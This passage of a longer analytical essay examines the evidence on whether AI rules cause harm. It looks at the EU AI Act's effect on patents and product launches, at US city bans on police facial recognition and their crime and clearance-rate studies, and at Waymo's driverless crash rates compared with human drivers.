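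Expectations can't explain much of the gap in large models either. The 2021 proposal focused on specific uses of AI, and legislators added the duties for general-purpose models during later negotiations, after the rapid rise of systems such as ChatGPT. A company deciding in 2021 whether to train a large model in Paris or San Francisco had little reason to fear duties that weren't in the bill. By 2023 it had a reason, so the Act could have discouraged companies from developing some European models that might have appeared in 2024. But the duties apply to any company that sells its model in Europe, including one that trains it in California.

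The postponement is also poor evidence that the Act did harm. Fudan University gives competitiveness as one motive, but also reports that the standards and guidelines companies needed to comply weren't ready. The delay does allow a test. If the high-risk rules were holding companies back, European firms that sell hiring or medical software should have gained when the Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, compared with European firms whose products the rules don't cover. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) predicted that a delay would do little for Europe's competitiveness and would damage its credibility as a rule-setter.

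### Counting AI patents

The most ambitious defence of the Act's record is *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper by Tomić and Dragičević (2026). They used a database of 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to study the GDPR, the European Green Deal (the EU's climate programme) and the AI Act, and concluded that none of the three had suppressed innovation. For the AI Act, they counted about 102,000 applications in neural networks, machine learning and knowledge-based systems, and treated 2021, the year the Act was proposed, as the start.

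Their simplest test compares 2021 with the yearly average for 2016 to 2020. AI applications rose by 97.9% from the EU, 78.6% from the US and 102.3% from the rest of the world. They stress that the EU's growth was 19 percentage points higher than that of the US, but it was also about four points lower than that of the rest of the world, so whether the EU did better or worse depends on the comparison group.

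This test would give much the same result even if nothing had happened in 2021. Suppose European AI applications grew by a steady 28% a year from 2016 to 2021, and American ones by 23%. The 2021 figure would then be about 97% above the earlier average in Europe and 78% above it in America, almost exactly what Tomić and Dragičević found. The European lead could therefore come from a difference in growth rates that predates the Act and was unaffected by it.

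Using data from the European Patent Office may also make Europe's performance look better than it was. American companies apply there when they want protection in Europe. If the prospect of the Act had made Europe a less attractive market, they might have applied there less often while inventing just as much at home, and the drop in their applications would look like a European success in these data.

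### The synthetic EU

Tomić and Dragičević also used synthetic control, with eleven possible donor countries, and matched the EU on its "core-AI share". The best-fitting mix was 50% the US, 22% Britain, 19% South Korea and 10% Switzerland (101% in total because of rounding). In 2021 the real EU's share was 3.8 percentage points above the synthetic EU's.

In the placebo tests, the EU's result ranked 7th out of 12, a p-value of 0.583, so the apparent gain is not unusual. With only 12 units, the lowest possible p-value is 0.083, so even a very large effect couldn't have reached the usual 0.05 level.

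The match before 2021 may be worse than the adequate fit they describe. They give the typical mismatch as 0.050. If that figure is on the same scale as the shares, it means five percentage points, which is more than the 3.8-point effect. Their Green Deal result suggests that it is on that scale, because the mismatch there was 0.122 and the estimated effect was 12.4 points, which they say reflects a gap that already existed.

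Tomić and Dragičević also had only one year of data for the period after the proposal, and the Commission published the proposal a third of the way through that year. Many of the applications in the remaining months must have come from research that was already under way. They accept that one year "prevents stronger claims", but in their conclusion they still count the AI Act among the cases where regulation did not suppress innovation.

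In another test, they included both the Act's arrival and a running count of EU policy documents on AI, starting years before the Act, in the same regression. The count was strongly associated with more European AI patents, but the Act's arrival wasn't. They infer that companies were responding early to the EU's growing commitment. But a count that can only go up will tend to match the growth of any technology that takes off in the same years, even after the researchers allow for a steady trend. If companies did respond early, that makes their synthetic EU less reliable, because the policy under study had already affected some of the years used to choose the weights.

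### What else could hide an effect

Even if Europe did better than expected, the Act may not be the reason. The EU was also spending heavily on technology over the same period, including about €15.3 billion for one part of its research programme. Tomić and Dragičević tried to separate the effect of regulation from that of subsidies but couldn't, because the two rose together with a correlation above 0.95, so they describe their result as the effect of both as a package. The largest item they list alongside the Act is the €43 billion Chips Act, which the EU adopted in 2023. Their test includes AI patents only for 2021, so the Chips Act can hardly have increased those patents.

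The Act also affects the donor countries, because American, British, Korean and Swiss companies must follow it when they sell AI in the EU. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that nearly half the companies that mention the Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, and that American companies are the largest group among these. This spillover was probably small in 2021, but it will spoil later studies, when there is finally enough data to run them.

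Patents are also a poor measure of what worries most critics, which is Europe's ability to build rivals to ChatGPT. A company can patent a useful method for inspecting car parts without getting any closer to building such a model, and the developers of the largest models can keep their most valuable methods secret instead of patenting them. Europe could therefore double its AI patents and still produce only three large models a year.

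Tomić and Dragičević repeatedly emphasise that EU innovation never declined in absolute terms. That refutes only the most extreme claim, that regulation stopped European innovation from growing. If the Act had prevented a fifth of the AI patent applications the EU would otherwise have had in 2021, the total would still have risen by the observed 98%, but it would have risen by 147% without the Act.

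### The GDPR result, and a filter that reverses it

The same paper found signs of harm from the GDPR. Applications for patents in computer security and cryptography, which Tomić and Dragičević use to represent privacy technology, grew less in the EU than in the US. The synthetic control estimate was also negative, at −4.6 percentage points, but it ranked third out of 12, so p was 0.25. Britain and Norway were among the supposedly untreated countries in that ranking, although the GDPR applied in both. (Neither had any weight in the synthetic EU, which was 70% American and 30% Japanese.)

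They then repeated the growth comparison using only what they call high-quality patents, and the European shortfall became a lead.

| Growth in applications | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy technology, all | +22.6% | +47.4% |
| Privacy technology, "high-quality" only | +70.9% | +44.2% |
| Core AI, all | +97.9% | +78.6% |
| Core AI, "high-quality" only | +126.7% | +104.9% |

They conclude that the GDPR discouraged trivial patents while leaving serious ones unharmed. This would be an important finding if their filter for serious patents measured quality, but it selects patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three countries. It would keep a patent from a team in Munich, Lyon and Eindhoven and drop one from a team in Boston, Austin and Seattle, even if the second invention were better. The finding may therefore reflect growing cooperation between European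 countries.

The figures don't show a fall in ordinary European patents either. The total grew by 22.6%, so ordinary patents could have fallen only if cross-border patents made up nearly a third of the total at the start. If cross-border patents made up a tenth, ordinary patents grew by about 17%.

Their checks also raised doubts about whether the GDPR data satisfy the parallel-trends assumption, and they think the pandemic explains part of the shortfall in the raw counts. So the raw figures are weak evidence that the GDPR harmed privacy technology, and the filtered figures are no stronger evidence that it helped.

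### Does regulation explain only 2% of the gap?

American governments and companies spend a larger share of national income on research and development than European ones do. Tomić and Dragičević tried to divide this gap among six causes, using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023. They attributed 51% to fragmented capital markets, 48% to the mix of industries, 34% to public research spending, 12% to venture capital, 8% to market size and 1.7% to regulation. The 95% interval for regulation runs from −4.0% to 9.7%.

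The 2% figure will probably be quoted often, and most readers will misread it. Its measure of regulation is an OECD index of product market rules, which covers matters such as state ownership and barriers to starting a business, rather than privacy or AI law. A country could pass the strictest AI law in the world without changing its score much.

The method would also miss some of the harm that critics allege. If the GDPR made American investors more reluctant to fund European start-ups, Europe would have less venture capital, and the calculation would attribute the harm to venture capital. Public research spending, another of the causes, is part of total research spending, so it is bound to "explain" some of the gap. The six shares add up to about 155%, which Tomić and Dragičević attribute to overlap between the causes. With that much overlap, any single share is hard to interpret.

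By their own figures, the gap was no wider in 2015–17 than in 2005, when it was 0.82% of GDP. In 2015–17 the EU averaged 1.98% and the US 2.78%, a gap of 0.80 points. The gap then averaged 1.08 points in 2018–20 and 1.33 in 2021–23, reaching 1.40 in 2023. This contradicts their claim that it widened steadily from 2005 to 2023, with no acceleration when any of the three policies arrived.

That timing proves little against the GDPR. European spending kept rising throughout, and the gap widened because American spending rose about three times as much, by 0.77 points against 0.24. These figures don't show whether Europe would have shared in the American surge without its privacy law.

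### AI in medical devices

A narrower study might avoid some of these problems. In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) tracked approved devices, new patent filings and venture capital for young companies in AI-enabled healthcare over six years, before and after the Act's announcement. They found no sustained, statistically significant change, except that one OECD source showed a difference in averages between EU and non-EU countries.

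Medical devices are a sensible place to look for harm from the AI Act. In the interviews for *Stakeholder Perspectives on Early Feasibility Studies for Digital Health Technologies*, by Graham and Nur Akcan, companies widely expected the Act to add to the rules they already had to follow, and smaller ones worried about the cost. The study is some evidence against the prediction that companies would leave Europe as soon as they heard about the law.

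The study provides little evidence about the law itself, though. Under the new timetable, the duties for AI built into products such as medical devices begin in August 2028, more than seven years after the announcement, so a firm with a device nearly ready in 2021 had good reason to continue. The study may also have had too little statistical power to detect a real decline.

*Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* dates the EU's Medical Device Regulation to May 2021, a month after the AI Act proposal, so either law could have caused a fall in approvals that spring. Approvals did not fall, which is a little reassuring because it suggests that the two laws together did no obvious damage, but demand for digital health care during the pandemic could have hidden some harm.

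### The accusation has the same weaknesses

Someone who rejects the patent study for these reasons can't then accept the US's 40 models and the EU's three as evidence that the Act held Europe back. That comparison has the same spillover problem, covers only one year and has no "before" period. Bradford noted in early 2024, before the Act was in force, that American companies were already investing six times as much in AI as European ones.

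Tomić and Dragičević report that AI patent applications rose by 51% in Britain and 87% in the EU. This raw comparison isn't enough to show that Britain was wrong to do without an AI Act, just as one that favoured Britain wouldn't be enough to show that critics are right about the Act holding Europe back.

*AI in Business* (Ion, 2025), a master's thesis, used difference-in-differences to compare the share of businesses using AI in France and Britain, with 2024 as the first year of treatment. As student work, it is useful here only as an example of design. It estimated that the Act lowered adoption in France by 35 percentage points (p = 0.089). But before Ion added control variables, the estimate was positive, because in the raw data adoption rose in France and fell in Britain. With one treated country, one comparison country and five years of data, a few controls can reverse the sign of the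 estimate.

The size of the estimate is another reason to doubt it. The thesis also includes official British statistics showing that only 15% of businesses were using AI in September 2024, and a 15% rate can't fall by 35 points. The main data came from a collection on Kaggle, a website where anyone can share datasets, and clearly measured something different. 2024 is again too early, since the first bans didn't apply until February 2025.

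Counting start-ups would be closer to what critics care about, and a researcher could compare the number founded in the EU and the US before and after April 2021. The start date would still be a problem, because ChatGPT set off an investment boom in late 2022, and American founders were better placed to benefit from it whatever the EU did. Young companies also tend to appear late in start-up databases. If the delay is longer for European companies, the latest years will show a European decline that later disappears.

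Whether Europe is behind also depends on what is being compared. Encompass' *AI can still be a headwind for the EU economy*, a commentary from October 2026, accepts that Europe trails in frontier laboratories and data centres. But it reports that a larger share of working-age adults use generative AI in the EU than in the US, and that the typical EU country ranks 27th in the world for ChatGPT messages per person, while the US ranks 51st. Chat messages are a crude measure, and Draghi said in 2025 that only 13% to 21% of Europe's small and medium-sized firms were using AI. Still, if the Act had seriously cut Europeans off from AI, figures like these ought to show it.

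### Products that arrived late or not at all

Withheld products are more direct evidence, because a company made a definite decision and gave a reason. Tomić and Dragičević cite two news reports from 2024. On 21 June, Bloomberg reported that Apple wouldn't roll out its new AI technology in the EU because of regulatory concerns. On 17 July, Axios reported that Meta wouldn't offer the EU its future multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text.

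Both announcements came before the AI Act entered into force, though people often blame the Act for them. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to make some of their features work with other companies' products. Meta complained about unpredictable European regulation in general, and its main dispute at the time was over using Europeans' posts to train its models, which the GDPR governs. Elon Musk also named the GDPR as the reason his company X restricted its use of European data for AI training, so repealing the AI Act would not have resolved that dispute or the other two.

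The companies' explanations are useful evidence, but each company had an interest in making the law look bad. Apple was arguing with the Commission over how to apply the Digital Markets Act, and telling European customers to blame Brussels for a missing feature puts pressure on the Commission. Apple may have been sincere, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company is unable to launch or would rather not make the changes a launch requires.

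The length of the delay also depended on the user's language. Apple's AI features reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones about five months later, in the spring of 2025. The first versions worked only in English, and Apple added French, German, Italian and Spanish in the same update that brought the features to the EU. Most Europeans would therefore have had to wait until then to use them in their own language under any law. The delay was a few months for an English speaker in Dublin but close to zero for someone in Lyon who speaks only French.

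A researcher would estimate the cost of a delay by multiplying the number of people affected, the length of the delay and the feature's monthly value to each person. For example, if 50 million people each lost something worth €1 a month for five months, the cost would be €250 million, or €25 million at 10 cents a month. The value per person is hard to estimate, and it should include only what the feature adds to the alternatives. Europeans without Apple's writing tools could still use ChatGPT, whereas Italians in April 2023 had lost ChatGPT itself, and even then programmers' output probably fell only slightly. The researcher would also have to subtract any benefit, such as features that work with rival devices or personal posts that stayed out of a training set.

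Delays may hurt small companies more, if they build their products on models that reach Europe late. The App Association, a trade group, commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 small technology companies and argues that rules in the EU and Britain slow access to the most advanced models and hold up launches. Surveys can reveal problems that patents and share prices would miss, although a trade group that campaigns against regulation isn't a neutral sponsor. The group also complains about Britain, which has no general AI law. If British companies face the same delays, the AI Act can't be the whole cause, and comparing Britain with the EU would show how much of the delay the Act causes.

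## City bans on police facial recognition

American bans on police facial recognition should be much easier to study than the AI Act, which covers the whole EU and so leaves researchers with a single treated unit. About two dozen American cities and counties have passed bans, on different dates, and hundreds of similar places have not.

Facial recognition software compares a photograph, often a still from a security camera, with a database of known faces and lists the closest matches. Police treat a match as a lead, which they should confirm by other means before arresting anyone.

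San Francisco passed the first ban in May 2019. According to TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*, its police had tested the technology from 2013 to 2017 but weren't using it when the ban passed. More bans followed in 2020, after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis. Supporters cited privacy and a 2019 federal study that found the software less accurate on people of colour. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 cities with bans by the end of 2020 and five more in 2021, but no new ones in 2022 or 2023.

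By then some places were lifting their bans. Virginia dropped its year-old ban on local police use in July 2022. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022) describes the new rules, which require the software to reach 98% accuracy in a federal test and bar police from using it for real-time surveillance or relying on a match as probable cause for a warrant. New Orleans reversed its ban the same month. Homicide reports there had risen 67% over two years compared with the two years before, and the police superintendent said officers needed technology to solve these crimes.

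### Crime rose without bans too

The 67% figure is poor evidence against the New Orleans ban. The council passed the ban in 2020 and it took effect in 2021, so a good part of the two years the figure covers came before the ban.

Murder also rose in cities that kept the technology. Detroit's police have used facial recognition since 2017, and the city's murder rate rose nearly 20% in 2020, according to The Conversation's *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* (2024). Murder rose more in New Orleans, but Manhattan Institute's *Spike and Recovery Homicide in Big Cities, 2018–23* shows that the cities that already had the highest murder rates had the biggest increases per person. New Orleans was one of the most violent cities in the country, so a fair comparison would use other cities where murder was already common.

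People make the same mistake when murders fall. London's police say facial recognition contributed to a fall in murders there. But American homicide also fell steeply in 2025, probably to the lowest rate since records began in 1900, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities*. Detroit's police had meanwhile cut their facial recognition searches by 91% in two years, but that doesn't show that facial recognition causes murder. New Orleans repealed its ban when murders nationwide were near their peak, so murders in the city would probably have fallen afterwards even if the council had kept the ban.

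### What different start dates add

When a rule takes effect in different places at different times, which economists call staggered adoption, it is easier to rule out a nationwide crime wave as the cause of a local rise in crime. In Massachusetts, Somerville banned police facial recognition in June 2019, Boston in June 2020 and Worcester in December 2021. If robberies had risen in all three cities in the summer of 2020, the likely cause would be something about that summer. If they had risen in each city after its own ban, relative to towns without one, any other explanation would require a coincidence in each of the three cities.

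The bans are less staggered than they look, because nearly all passed between mid-2019 and the end of 2021, when the country also had a pandemic and mass protests. Repeals could help researchers measure the bans' effects, as the return of ChatGPT did in the Italian studies. But the usual methods assume that places keep the rules they adopt, so researchers would have to analyse Virginia and New Orleans separately.

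Staggered dates can also lead to a wrong estimate. For years, researchers usually put all places and years into one difference-in-differences regression, which uses places that already have the rule as comparisons for places that get it later. Suppose each city would have 100 robberies every year without facial recognition software. The software reduces that number by 10 in a city's first year with it and by 30 in the second, as detectives get better at using it.

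| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A (adopts in year 2) | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| City B (adopts in year 3) | 100 | 100 | 90 |

From year 1 to year 2, robberies fall by 10 in A and stay level in B, which gives the correct estimate of −10. From year 2 to year 3, they fall by 10 in B and by 20 in A, so the estimate for B is −10 − (−20) = +10. The software seems to increase robberies in B only because robberies in A were still falling. The regression averages the two estimates, and the result is zero.

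Analysts can fix this by comparing each city only with cities that haven't yet adopted the software or never do, then averaging the results. Comparing A and B with a third city that stayed at 100 without the software would give the right estimates of −10 and then −30 for A, and −10 for B. Callaway and Sant'Anna published a widely used version of this method in 2021. For the same reason, *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) drops any group that already had the rule when the data begin.

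Cities choose when to act, and no choice of comparison cities fully solves that problem. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) shows that if start dates are random, even the standard regression gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average of the effects. But cities often act in response to recent events, which *Large-Sample Properties of the Synthetic Control Method under Selection on Unobservables* (2023) discusses as "dynamic selection". Suppose a city that usually has 50 murders a year has 70 in a bad year, buys facial recognition software in response, and then has 50 again. A study could credit the software with saving 20 lives when murders had only returned to their usual level.

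### Adoption in 268 cities

The largest study of facial recognition and crime examines cities' adoption of the technology, not bans. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, reports that 54 of those cities used the technology by the end of the period. Adoption was associated with lower rates of felony violence and homicide, with larger reductions in cities that adopted earlier. The 2024 study's abstract doesn't give the size of either effect. In an opinion article, Thaddeus and Natasha Johnson wrote that "when applied responsibly, facial recognition saves lives".

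They used a fixed-effects regression, which has the flaw described above. But if the benefits grow over time, as they believe, it would make their estimate too small, so the flaw is no reason to dismiss the result.

A more serious doubt is that the adopters may have differed from other cities in ways that changed over time. A police force that buys new software early is probably better funded or keener on new methods, and it may also have been adding cameras and crime analysts in the same years. The regression's estimate of the software's effect would then include the effects of those changes. The researchers say their tests supported parallel trends, which gives some reassurance about the years before adoption, but the tests can't rule out other changes that coincided with adoption.

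The study also found no added racial disparity in arrests for violent crimes. Johnson, Johnson and McCurdy (2022) had linked police use of the technology across 1,136 cities to higher arrest rates for Black people and lower ones for white people. Their data covered only 2016, so they can't show how arrests changed when police got the software. The data also covered arrests in general, not just those for violent crimes, so both findings could be true.

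### What happened after bans

In the conference paper *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, Kim and Joo (2025) studied bans directly and found that clearance rates fell significantly after full bans. A clearance rate is the share of reported crimes that police count as solved, usually because they have arrested and charged someone. The abstract does not give the size of the fall.

Clearance rates can fall for reasons unrelated to a ban. If detectives solve 50 of 100 murders one year and 55 of 130 the next, the rate falls from 50% to 42% even though they solved more murders. Most bans came just as murders were rising. Comparison with cities that had no ban can remove the effect of the national rise, but not the effect of any extra rise in the cities that passed bans.

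Some cities also changed other police policies when they banned facial recognition. Austin's ban was part of a 2020 resolution that restricted tear gas, chokeholds and no-knock warrants too. If those changes, or low morale among officers, made detectives less effective, researchers would wrongly attribute the decline to the facial recognition ban.

Kim and Joo found a similar fall in clearance rates for all races and genders, and argue that this challenges assumptions about biased technology. That doesn't follow, because an arrest clears a case even if the police charged the wrong person. Software that misidentified Black suspects more often could still raise clearance rates equally for everyone.

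*Facing the Facts*, an undergraduate thesis (Taliaferro, 2025), compares eight Massachusetts cities that banned police facial recognition with the rest of a 293-city sample. A simple regression showed no statistically significant effect at the 5% level on any of twelve measures of crime. Vandalism and other property damage rose by 4.2 incidents per 100,000 people a month, but this was significant only at the 10% level, and twelve tests are likely to produce about one such result by chance. Under Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, the rise was not significant at either level. The estimate for burglary under that method was positive in quarterly data and negative in monthly data.

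These results don't show that bans are harmless. The simple estimate for robbery was almost exactly zero, but its 95% interval includes rises and falls of up to nearly a third of the average rate. The thesis also lists two sets of ban dates, which differ for six of the eight cities, by nearly a year for Springfield. These differences matter most for its other test, which compares crime just before and after each ban, in some versions using only one day on either side.

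The Massachusetts data allow a placebo test. Police in Boston, Brookline, Cambridge and Somerville had used the state's facial recognition service before their bans, while the other four cities with bans had no reported use. If losing the technology increases crime, the increase should appear only in the first four. A similar rise in the other four would suggest that the cause was something else about cities that pass bans.

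### Could so few searches matter?

After New Orleans lifted its ban, police there ran 13 facial recognition searches from October 2022 to July 2023. Five produced possible identities, two of which were bad matches, and no search led to an arrest. Detroit police ran about 100 searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that only one of the nine gave police a lead.

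These numbers make large effects hard to believe, at least in cities like these. Suppose a city has 200 murders a year and facial recognition prevents 5% of them, or ten. At the New Orleans rate, police would get about four usable leads a year, so each lead would have to prevent two or three murders. The software might also deter people who know about it, but police often keep their use of it quiet.

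Clearance rates raise a similar problem. If Detroit's 100 searches in 2023 had succeeded as often as those in 2025, they would have produced about 11 leads. In a city with 2,000 violent crimes a year, 11 extra solved cases would raise the clearance rate by about half a percentage point. Wheeler's *CCTV and clearance rates paper published* describes a study in which police cameras raised clearance rates for nearby crimes by about two percentage points, mostly for thefts. Facial recognition depends largely on camera images, so losing it should usually reduce clearance rates less than losing the cameras would.

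But the low counts come from cities with strict rules, and other forces may search far more. Mengesha and colleagues cite about 60,000 searches by seven federal agencies up to April 2023, and note that nobody systematically counts searches by state and local police. Official figures may also be incomplete. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans facial recognition cameras* (2025) described police use of the technology that the city's count of 13 searches would not include.

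Some officers in cities with bans asked other forces to run facial recognition searches for them. MacMillan (2024), also in The Washington Post, found that San Francisco police had made at least five such requests since 2019, none of which produced a match. Austin police received at least 13 sets of results from the nearby town of Leander, and some seem to have identified suspects. One Austin detective wrote to a Leander officer that the robbery unit had recommended contacting him. San Francisco's former district attorney alleged that the city's police sent wanted notices to other forces hoping they would run the photos. The department denied this.

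As with Italians who used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, this evasion reduces a ban's measured effect. It also makes a big fall in clearance rates less plausible, because either these 18 searches are most of those made despite the bans, and detectives seldom wanted the tool enough to break the rules, or they are a small fraction, and police largely kept access to it. A ban could still do serious damage if detectives badly needed the searches and mostly obeyed the law. Records of how often each force searched before its ban, and how many cases those searches solved, would help test whether detectives needed them that much.

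### Solved crimes, wrongful arrests and surveillance

MacMillan counted at least seven Americans, six of them Black, whom police had wrongly arrested after facial recognition searches. The true number is probably higher, because the count includes only arrests that reached a court or the press. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these arrests without a count of local searches.

In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Bambauer argues that objections about privacy and racially biased error probably fail the "Compared to what?" test. The challenge is fair because eyewitnesses also misidentify people. Researchers could partly answer it by comparing wrongful arrests that began with software to those that began with a witness. Bans should also be compared with strict rules, which a city could choose instead. Detroit, for example, tightened its rules in a settlement with a man its police had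 wrongly arrested, and kept the technology for a few serious cases.

Even with better data, the harms would still be in different units. Taliaferro compared the vandalism that facial recognition might prevent, worth about $122,000 a year, with a $300,000 payment to a wrongly arrested man in Michigan. But the payment may differ greatly from the harm the arrest did to him, and it doesn't account for the harm of keeping millions of other people's faces in a police database.

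According to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, about three million people have walked past the London police's live cameras, which have made eight false identifications. Police stopped four of the misidentified people to check them. These figures will reassure someone mainly worried about mistakes. But someone who objects to police scanning people they don't suspect of anything will count three million intrusions, a number that more accurate software wouldn't reduce.

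## Driverless cars: a choice whose results can be counted

Researchers know a good deal about how often driverless cars crash, whereas nobody systematically counts American police's facial recognition searches. Federal rules have required companies to report driverless car crashes since 2021. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, also publishes the number of miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. Dividing crashes by miles gives a crash rate, and police records give a similar rate for human drivers in the same cities. A regulator who allows or forbids driverless cars is therefore choosing between two kinds of driver whose crash rates can be measured, which makes this the easiest AI rule to evaluate.

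### Permits, a suspension and a freeway ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which lets a company serve the public. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies can test with a driver, six have received a permit to test without one, and three have received one to deploy cars with no driver, although the paper also describes Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit.

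In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, then dragged her along the road as it pulled over. Three weeks later the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

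The DMV's latest, narrower decision barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, 2026). Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 six days earlier, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. None of the cars hit anything or injured anyone. But similar incidents had led to a restriction in May, and the DMV said the problem had continued despite Waymo's corrections. The order covers both deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

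When New York City let Waymo start testing in 2025, a trained specialist had to sit behind the wheel, and the state did not allow a driverless taxi service. New York therefore had no driverless crashes to count, and any estimate of what it lost or avoided has to come from other cities' records.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, whoever was at fault. The human benchmark is 3.77, so Waymo's rate was 82% lower. Crashes involving a serious injury or death were 95% lower, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

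The benchmark starts with police-reported crashes and estimated miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo then adjusts it for location, because dense districts have more crashes per mile and its cars do more of their driving there than human drivers do. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, for an average of three. If Waymo does three quarters of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is five.

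Waymo also raises the benchmark to account for crashes that people never reported. A federal estimate puts these at 32% of injury crashes, so every 68 crashes in police records represent 100 actual crashes, and the benchmark rises by 47%. The correction is uncertain because reporting habits may differ between cities, but it doesn't matter much here. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

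### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, addressed the reporting problem by removing trivial incidents from the driverless records and leaving the human records alone. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reduced 1,692 federal reports from 2021 to 2024 to 736 crashes on public roads, then read each description and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have told the police. They thought this was at least possible for 22% of the crashes, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles.

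Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06 (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% lower. The judgments were subjective, but this method and Waymo's have different weaknesses, and both show a large reduction.

The results are less consistent city by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, though that figure is based on two crashes. The San Francisco reduction is probably understated, because Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including the suburbs. They put the human rate of injury crashes in that area at 1.27 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, more than five times as high, and the correction for unreported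 crashes explains only a small part of the difference.

A deliberately harsh comparison shows how much could depend on this. Waymo's rate of 0.67 includes minor injuries that few people would report to the police. Teoh and colleagues' overall human rate is 1.49, with no allowance for unreported crashes or busier streets. Even on those terms, Waymo's rate is less than half the human one. I

t would take a very strange set of errors to erase the difference altogether.

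Some of the gap in injuries arises because nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside to be hurt. If the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the occupied cars' did, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would have been about 40% higher, still far below the human rate. The sample is too small to show much about particular kinds of crash. Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists, but Teoh and colleagues found only three reportable ones, which gives a rate slightly above the human one, with a very large margin of error.

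Waymo's employees wrote most of the research behind its method. Journals have reviewed that research, and anyone can check the crashes against the federal reports. The mileage is harder to check because Waymo publishes it voluntarily, and the IIHS study depends on the same figures. But Waymo would have to be overstating its mileage more than fivefold for that alone to explain the 82% reduction.

Insurance claims offer another check on the number of crashes, but not on the number of miles driven. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers generally, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent cars. Waymo's advantage therefore doesn't come mainly from having newer cars.

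Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's constantly changing software makes firm conclusions difficult. The newest software always has the fewest miles behind it. But the record is fairly recent. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of its total comes from the following six months.

### How many miles it takes to rule out deaths

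Fatal crashes are so rare that even a dangerous car can go a long way without one. If they happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

If no deaths are observed, the upper limit on the death rate is about three divided by the miles driven. Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning in a 2016 report for RAND, an American research institute. Human drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. The formula can't be applied to the disasters that California's vetoed AI safety bill was meant to prevent, because nobody has a count of exposures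 comparable to miles driven.

Even a fleet with a death rate 80% below that of human drivers would have only a 55% chance of passing the test by driving 275 million miles without a death. Failing the test would therefore be weak evidence that the cars were dangerous.

Waymo has now driven almost that far, but its record includes a death. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human benchmark also includes crashes in which the driver was not at fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one. One fatal crash raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, two raise it to 6.3/n and three to 7.8/n.

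The human figure of 1.09 needs replacing too, because it covers every kind of road and counts deaths. Driverless Future argues for counting fatal crashes instead, since one crash can kill several people. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeways, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash, as Waymo had done by the end of 2024.

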